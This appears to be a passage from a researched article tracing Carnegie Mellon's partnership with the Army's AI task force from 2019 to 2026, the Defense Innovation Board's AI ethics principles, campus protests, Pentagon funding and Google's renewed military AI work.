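Danks gave the interview as co-host of a visit by the Defense Innovation Board, which the Pentagon had asked in July 2018 to draft ethical principles for military AI. The board met invited experts at Carnegie Mellon on 13 March 2019 and held a public listening session there the next day. The board had planned an earlier public session at Harvard but had to cancel it because of the federal government shutdown, according to its *AI Principles*. The Pittsburgh session was therefore its first public meeting on the subject.

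The university's invitation linked the session to the launch of the task force. It asked people to register by 8 March and come to the student centre on the afternoon of 14 March. The same page of Carnegie Mellon University's *News Briefs* lists spring break as 8 to 14 March. There is no evidence that anyone chose the date to keep students away, but a day during spring break was a poor time to hear from them.

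The board did consult critics of military AI in its closed sessions at the three universities it visited. They included Lucy Suchman, who had co-written the academics' letter to Google, and a representative of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Carnegie Mellon's participants were Danks, the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, Martial Hebert, head of the Robotics Institute (of which NREC is part), and Paul Nielsen, chief executive of the Software Engineering Institute. The published list does not include Strauss, Ekern or Crowther, but some participants asked the board to withhold their names.

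McQuade answered the press's questions about the task force as Carnegie Mellon's vice president for research, and he was also a member of the Defense Innovation Board. The board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that he presented the draft principles at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019 and led the discussion before a unanimous vote. He was helping to write ethical rules for a department that paid for a large share of his own university's research, though both jobs were public knowledge and a board like this needs people who know the field. He said the board had heard from people across the whole range of opinion, including some "who believe there is no ethical use of AI" (quoted in CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*).

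The board recommended that the Pentagon's use of AI, in combat and outside it, should be:

- **responsible**: people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for how systems are built and used, and for the outcomes;
- **equitable**: the department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people;
- **traceable**: technical experts understand how a system works and can audit its methods and data sources;
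- **reliable**: each system has a well-defined domain of use, and the department tests it for that domain throughout its life;
- **governable**: a system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut it down if it starts to misbehave.

Reliability is the principle most relevant to Danks's hospital, since it would require testing a classifier on the kind of images it will process in use. The last principle caused the most argument. Members debated what their chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called the "off button concern", and added wording on deactivation during the meeting, according to FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense*. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, had asked for more, including human control over every AI-equipped weapon and weapons that disarm or return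 to base when they lose contact with their operators. The board explained in its supporting document that the Pentagon already has weapons without AI that it cannot call back after a certain point, and that a higher standard for AI could constrain the Pentagon.

The board's principles set conditions on how the Pentagon builds and uses AI but did not prohibit any application outright. Google's 2018 principles, despite their gaps, had ruled out weapons. The board's principles were also only advice. "This is our proposal to them, this is not their policy", Schmidt said.

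Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) explained that the board's guidance was meant to reassure the public, including potential partners in Silicon Valley. The Pentagon had turned to the board the month after Google decided to withdraw from Project Maven, when defense officials were worried about losing the argument over military AI. Google's withdrawal had at least an indirect effect on Carnegie Mellon, because the university's vice president for research spent part of the following year helping the Pentagon regain trust.

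### The project tied to Maven

In September 2019 the Pittsburgh public radio station WESA reported that the task force's second project was an offshoot of Project Maven. The project aimed to build an algorithm to analyse data from drones, other overhead sensors and the ground and identify "targets and objects of interest". Tunnard, the reporter, wrote that the algorithm would help commanders make decisions but would not make them itself. Colonel Doug Matty, the task force's deputy director, told him it would give commanders more and better options, for purposes ranging from finding and engaging targets to surveillance.

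Matty also said that the project would let the Army "generate effects without kinetic mechanisms". Tunnard took this to mean watching from miles above without troops on the ground. In military usage, "kinetic" refers to physical force such as shelling and bombing, so Matty more likely meant getting results without firing anything. That reading is hard to reconcile with his other explanation, that the project supported long-range precision fires (artillery and missiles).

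The link with artillery matters more than the link with Maven. Matty told Fox News that Maven was focused on supporting intelligence operations, though Google's employees had feared that labelling objects in video would end up contributing to lethal strikes. Helping weapons find their targets, by contrast, was an openly stated purpose of the task force.

The project was not entirely secret before September. In March, Easley had described a second pilot, a search for tanks in imagery, which was very likely the same project. But he did not mention Maven, and Tunnard found that the university had given no notice of the work.

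This makes McQuade's February statement look more misleading than the university's press releases. Their phrase "situational awareness" at least covered the target-finding project, while his "immediate focus" on maintenance and logistics left it out. He may have described the plan as he understood it, because Easley's remarks came more than three weeks later and described the pilots as recent. But Sheftick later listed recognizing military vehicles in images among the task force's first projects. Anyone on campus who relied on McQuade's account would have misunderstood what the Army was doing at NREC.

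Carnegie Mellon's own role is less clear. Tunnard wrote that the university was pursuing Maven initiatives, but the only person he interviewed about the project was an Army officer, and he identified no university researcher or contract. The task force had its own officers and data scientists at NREC. Matty said the centre's engineers had already solved the sensor problems his team needed to solve for automated recognition, so the university had at least supplied the building, equipment and earlier engineering. He also said the task force drew on the Software Engineering Institute, which had worked on similar drone video in 2018, but he did not connect the institute with this project. It is unknown whether any professor or student wrote code for the project.

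Rob Toth, who ran the university's small liaison office for the task force, told Sheftick that Carnegie Mellon's entire faculty and staff supported the programme, although Strauss, at least, did not.

### How reporters used Google's example

WESA did not mention Google when it covered the launch in February, in the story that WITF also carried. The critics it cited were Elon Musk and more than 100 other technology leaders, who had warned the United Nations about autonomous weapons in 2017. By September it had a project tied to Maven, and Google's petition appeared in the second paragraph. (WESA receives funding from Carnegie Mellon, which it disclosed in both stories.)

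The Post-Gazette used the protest as background, to show that Ekern's unease was part of a wider dispute in the technology industry. NEXTpittsburgh presented Google and KAIST as examples of successful refusal, then quoted Crowther's hope for something similar in Pittsburgh. It wrongly described the KAIST boycotters as researchers affiliated with the school, when they were outsiders who threatened to stop working with it. The error makes outside pressure look like an internal revolt, and so makes KAIST look like a precedent for what Crowther wanted.

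Task & Purpose, the military news site that published Britzky's article, contrasted Google's promise not to build AI for weapons with the Army's determination to go ahead. Its quotations from Wareham, Murray and Esper came from NEXTpittsburgh, so its headline about people being nervous is not evidence of further opposition. None of these four outlets offered evidence in 2019 that Google's withdrawal had brought the Army to Pittsburgh. Breaking Defense had suggested that link, and the Post-Gazette repeated it in December 2018 in a story that the CMU Robotics Institute reposted.

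### Why refusal worked differently at a university

Google's management held the Maven contract, and thousands of employees told management to give it up. At Carnegie Mellon, professors usually bring in research grants themselves and choose what to work on. As Jahanian said, anyone who objects to military research can do something else. This freedom is valuable, but it also removes much of the pressure that worked at Google, because willing colleagues can continue the programme when others opt out. To stop the work altogether, the critics would have had to ask the university to forbid it, which would have restricted other professors' freedom to choose their research.

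The Army also needed less from the university's staff than the Pentagon had wanted from Google. It had brought its own people to NREC and was signing agreements with other universities, so a boycott by some Carnegie Mellon faculty would at most have slowed the Army down.

There were few known protesters. In September 2018 about ten SDS members had handed out fliers at a campus conference where Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics were recruiting. Coverage of the task force in 2019 reported no mass petition, faculty vote or resignation at the university. Some people may have kept quiet out of caution. In 2017 Pollak had expected that challenging colleagues over military robots would make his life as a student and instructor there harder. He also recalled that students had objected as early as 2007, when an editorial in The Tartan argued that killer robots were a moral and a branding problem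 for Carnegie Mellon. That was eleven years before Google's employees warned about damage to their company's brand.

Google's protesters included dozens of senior engineers whom the company could not easily replace. Of the Carnegie Mellon critics whom reporters named in February 2019, only Crowther worked in a field where the Army needed help. Ekern studied writing and German, and Strauss taught economics.

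## The partnership and the argument over military AI, 2020 to 2026

Much of what the Army did at Carnegie Mellon after 2019 was teaching, although critics that year had worried about what it would build there. In July 2020 the task force and the university welcomed a first class of "AI scholars", 20 Army officers and five civilian employees, who would start two-year master's degrees in data science or data engineering that August. Brigadier General Matt Easley, still the task force's director, said that AI would make the Army's "warfighting and business systems faster, more effective and less expensive", according to the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Welcomes Inaugural Class of AI Scholars* (2020).

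The Army wanted its own developers. Training them makes it less dependent on the goodwill of engineers at companies like Google, although neither Easley nor Michael McQuade, who spoke for the university, gave that as a reason. Chapman (2022) reported in *AFC recognizes Army AI Scholar and Technician Program graduates* that the scholars' programme and a second one for technicians had produced more than 40 graduates by September 2022.

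### From task force to AI2C

By October 2021 the Army had renamed the task force the Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C), which remained at Carnegie Mellon and under Army Futures Command. In *Army’s Pittsburgh-based center accelerates development of AI applications*, Park (2021) reported that the center coordinated AI work across the Army, ran courses with the university and advised the teams in charge of the Army's modernisation priorities. For one of those teams, it turned a concept into a working system in ten months.

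Park, a captain at the centre, also wrote that the Army had put the unit in Pittsburgh "specifically so it could take part" in the city's technology scene and work with its companies. He mentioned start-ups, large technology firms with offices there, and Carnegie Mellon's graduates, but not Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. His article was promotional and came three years after the decision, so it is weak evidence of what Army leaders were thinking in 2018. It does fit the ordinary reasons they gave at the time.

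In March 2024, AI2C soldiers also worked in the field, flying test drones and fixing software with a cavalry squadron at a NATO exercise in Germany. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) announces a permanent career field for AI officers and includes a photograph of these soldiers.

In August 2025 Joseph Welch, deputy to the head of Army Futures Command, told a conference that AI2C and a sister unit, the Army Software Factory, would spread a general understanding of AI through the Army, eventually down to rifle squads. Most soldiers would learn to adapt existing data platforms to a commander's needs rather than build new ones. Welch wanted the Army to use training and exercises to work out which decisions people should keep, and to "learn what guardrails may need to look like". FedTech (2025) called the two units "linchpins" of the training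 effort.

### Whom AI2C reports to in late 2026

Army Futures Command merged with the Army's training command in October 2025 to form the Transformation and Training Command, or T2COM (Edwards, 2025, *Army Futures Command, TRADOC Merge to Form T2COM*). In February 2026 the Army activated a Futures and Concepts Command of more than 25,000 people under T2COM (Borgeson, 2026, *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM*). By that spring, according to the U.S. Army, the new command included the Army's research and engineering organisation, the Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM).

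On 30 September that year, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, announced a four-star command for unmanned and autonomous warfare. A day later the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered an Army counterpart, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM), according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). The Army then turned the Futures and Concepts Command into FASCOM. It now lists AI2C within DEVCOM, and DEVCOM within FASCOM.

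The chain of command above FASCOM is less clear. Its predecessor reported to T2COM, but *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) describes FASCOM as a component of Hegseth's new Autonomous Warfare Command. FASCOM could report to both, because an Army headquarters can report to the Army for people and equipment and to a joint command for operations. AI2C reported directly to Army Futures Command in 2021, and it is also unclear when it moved down into DEVCOM.

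Lawrence (2026) reports in *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* that FASCOM's first assignments include autonomous units for "fires" (artillery and missiles), armoured reconnaissance and watercraft. These differ greatly from the maintenance, logistics and disaster relief in Carnegie Mellon's press releases of 2018 and 2019. AI2C is under FASCOM, but that does not show that it is building such units, and the word "autonomous" does not specify whether a person would approve each target. The Army describes AI2C's own work as training, putting AI into Army operations and developing AI products. It still oversees a leadership course at Carnegie Mellon.

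### The rally of February 2024

In February 2024 dozens of activists rallied at Carnegie Mellon against what they called "the CMU-to-war-machine pipeline". One of the organising groups wanted the university to cut ties with the US military and its contractors, a demand the war in Gaza had made more urgent. Against Carceral Tech, a local group that co-sponsored the rally, asked the university to bar defence contractors from recruiting and speaking on campus. It also urged students to refuse to work for companies or on research projects it considered complicit in militarism.

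That appeal to students was much like Georgia Crowther's in 2019, when she asked fellow roboticists to act as conscientious objectors. Students had also objected to contractors' recruiting before, handing out fliers about it in 2018. In 2019, critics had asked who approved the Army's task force and whether it would lead to autonomous weapons. The main changes in 2024 were that critics raised Gaza and objected to the university's whole relationship with the arms industry, including its decades-old ties with Lockheed Martin, which has supplied fighter jets to Israel, and its security institute's partnership with Raytheon.

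Unlike a ban on military research, a ban on recruiters would also leave professors free to choose their own projects. Darya Kharabi, a graduate and an organiser with Against Carceral Tech, accepted that the university could not necessarily control its research funding, but said it could control "the normalization of militarism on campus".

It is doubtful that a ban would achieve much. The university's surveys found that fewer than 1 per cent of employed graduates from 2020 to 2023 took their first job in the defence industry. That is too few to call a "pipeline", though the figure may miss people who joined technology companies with military customers. Cella Sum, a doctoral student, had worked for a defence contractor after her first degree and helped to develop a game simulating battles in the Middle East before she quit. By 2024 she was organising with Against Carceral Tech.

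### $2.8 billion

PublicSource searched federal records and found that the Defense Department had committed more than $2.8 billion to Carnegie Mellon since fiscal year 2008. Among highly selective private research universities, only MIT (about $18 billion) and Johns Hopkins (about $15.5 billion) had received more.

These totals are commitments spread over many years. Carnegie Mellon spent nearly $200 million of Defense Department research money in fiscal 2022, about 43 per cent of its research spending. In fiscal 2017, the year before the Army set up its task force, it spent $194 million, including money passed on by other grant-holders. The task force therefore brought no obvious surge in military funding, which had probably fallen when adjusted for inflation. Of the roughly $1.1 billion in contracts active in early 2024, more than $1 billion was for the Software Engineering Institute, which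 the university was running long before the task force arrived.

Emelia Probasco, a military veteran who works at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, defended such funding. She told PublicSource that it is often "far removed" from weapons and supports healthcare, cybersecurity, office systems and basic research that "never sees a conflict". She also thought the world might be much worse if universities took no part in defence research, because their researchers argue openly and publish their evidence.

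Carnegie Mellon's awards partly support what she said. They included about $5.4 million for delivering trauma care autonomously on the battlefield and $8.6 million for a portable artificial lung. Her point about openness doesn't apply to the secret work at the Software Engineering Institute, where most of the contract money goes.

Michael Klare, a professor emeritus of peace and security studies at Hampshire College, said the money would make Carnegie Mellon "a bastion of AI researchers and robotic researchers developing tools for warfare" rather than going to climate change, poverty or rebuilding Pittsburgh. He called it hypocritical to present this as work for the common good.

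If the university turned the money down, though, the Pentagon would be very unlikely to spend it on Pittsburgh's poor. Klare's argument is stronger when applied to researchers' time, because a professor who works on an Army problem has less time for other work. Illah Nourbakhsh, whose robotics lab takes no military money, said that many colleagues cannot afford to follow him because they have to find their own funding. That weakens the university's standard reply that faculty are free to choose, which its president, Farnam Jahanian, gave in 2019 and a spokesman repeated in 2024. Nourbakhsh still opposed a rule against defence funding, since other research can also do harm. He preferred to teach students to judge for themselves.

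### "Weapons research" and the drone factories

Peter Kerwin, the spokesman, also told PublicSource that Carnegie Mellon does not conduct weapons research. He said its defence work was in "healthcare, engineering and cybersecurity" and allowed the university to take part in discussions about ethics. Jahanian and the philosopher David Danks had made a similar argument five years earlier.

Kerwin's claim depends on a narrow definition of a weapon. One award, worth more than $13 million, was for research on tools that recognise threats and could increase a soldier's "lethality and survivability". Such software helps a soldier find an enemy to fire at, though it does not fire itself. The university's robotics centre, NREC, had earlier built the sensing and autonomy packages for an unmanned combat vehicle. Kerwin may well be right if "weapons research" means designing the gun or the warhead, but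 most of the university's critics would also include the software that guides it.

By the summer of 2026 Carnegie Mellon was promoting its military work with little of this caution. In July it took part in a defence summit at the Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, where NREC and its partners, including two American drone manufacturers, announced a plan to automate drone production. They intend to develop robotic production, inspection and testing systems that manufacturers can install in their factories. The project draws on more than $50 million of the university's investments, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Advances Defense Manufacturing and Military Education* (2026). The announcement does not specify whether any of the drones would carry weapons. Jahanian said that partnerships like those at the summit would "strengthen national security and American competitiveness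 for generations to come".

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, praised the university's work on robotics and AI and hoped for more of it. Andrew Moore, the former dean who had left for Google in 2018, also attended, as head of the start-up Lovelace AI. Carnegie Robotics, a company that grew out of the university, said the Army had picked it for the next phase of a self-driving supply vehicle programme. This phase could be worth up to $400 million and cover more than 750 vehicles, similar to the convoys Mark Esper had described at the task force's launch.

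The university's websites have changed as well. Carnegie Mellon's *Military Education and Workforce Preparation* dates its partnership with the military back more than a century and names "the need to maintain a decisive edge" as the one constant, almost the words Esper used in 2019. A photograph of an armoured vehicle firing a missile illustrates one of the courses. *Building Mission-ready Technology and Talent* says the university helps to "move emerging technologies to deployment".

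### The Pentagon ends its fellowships

Student critics had spent years asking Carnegie Mellon to loosen its ties with the military. In early 2026 the Pentagon ended one of those ties, the senior service college fellowships that send experienced officers to study at civilian institutions. Hegseth cancelled them at Carnegie Mellon and 21 other institutions, including Harvard and MIT. He complained of bias and said the Pentagon would no longer invest in institutions that "fail to sharpen our leaders' warfighting capabilities". The policy was to take effect in autumn 2026, and officers already enrolled could finish. Aiken reported in *Pentagon to cancel military fellowships at Carnegie Mellon* that it affected five students at the university.

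Hegseth's quoted complaints were about universities in general. The Pentagon's conditions for partner institutions included minimal public opposition to the department, so a campus protest could count against a university. But there is no evidence that the 2024 rally affected the decision.

Chuck Carney, a university spokesman, said the change would not affect "any research programs or activities", cooperative agreements or other degrees and training. He added that the university's courses reached more than 1,300 senior officers and that its programmes helped to keep 150 AI-trained Army personnel in the region. The loss of five fellowships is small by comparison. The Pentagon went on using the university as a source of technology, although Hegseth had objected to it as a place to educate strategists. That summer senior members of the Army War College made their annual visit to see the university's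 research, Carnegie Mellon University reported in August.

### Google returns to military AI

Project Maven continued after Google left. By August 2026 the Army was introducing captains and majors at its staff college to the project's descendant, the Maven Smart System, which processes battlefield imagery and video to help commanders decide faster (AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026)).

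Google never ruled out defence work entirely, although Nolan writes that the 2018 protest left it wary of such projects. In February 2025 it removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

This permits much more than the Maven contract, which was for help recognising objects in video. Under the agreement, the Pentagon "should not" use Google's technology to conduct mass surveillance inside the United States, or in autonomous weapons that people do not adequately supervise. Legal experts told Fortune that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the terms as obliging Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the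 deal, wrote that Google "can't veto usage".

Nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter when news of the likely deal leaked, and the total later reached about a thousand, compared with more than 4,000 in 2018. This time Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military, and it kept the contract.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven (not the writer of the Fortune article), thought layoffs had weakened the employees' position. She also said that after 2018 Google had closed many of its internal mailing lists, where many employees had first heard of Maven.

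Google also risked a heavier penalty for refusing than it had when it left Maven in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Anthropic, another AI company, refused them and lost its military business. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic was challenging these actions in court as of May.

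The employees' position in 2026 was closer to that of Carnegie Mellon's critics in 2019. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the deal because management had never clearly announced it. The researcher hoped to use what leverage they had to get management to commit at least to more transparency. Two Carnegie Mellon students had asked their vice provost for much the same thing in April 2018.
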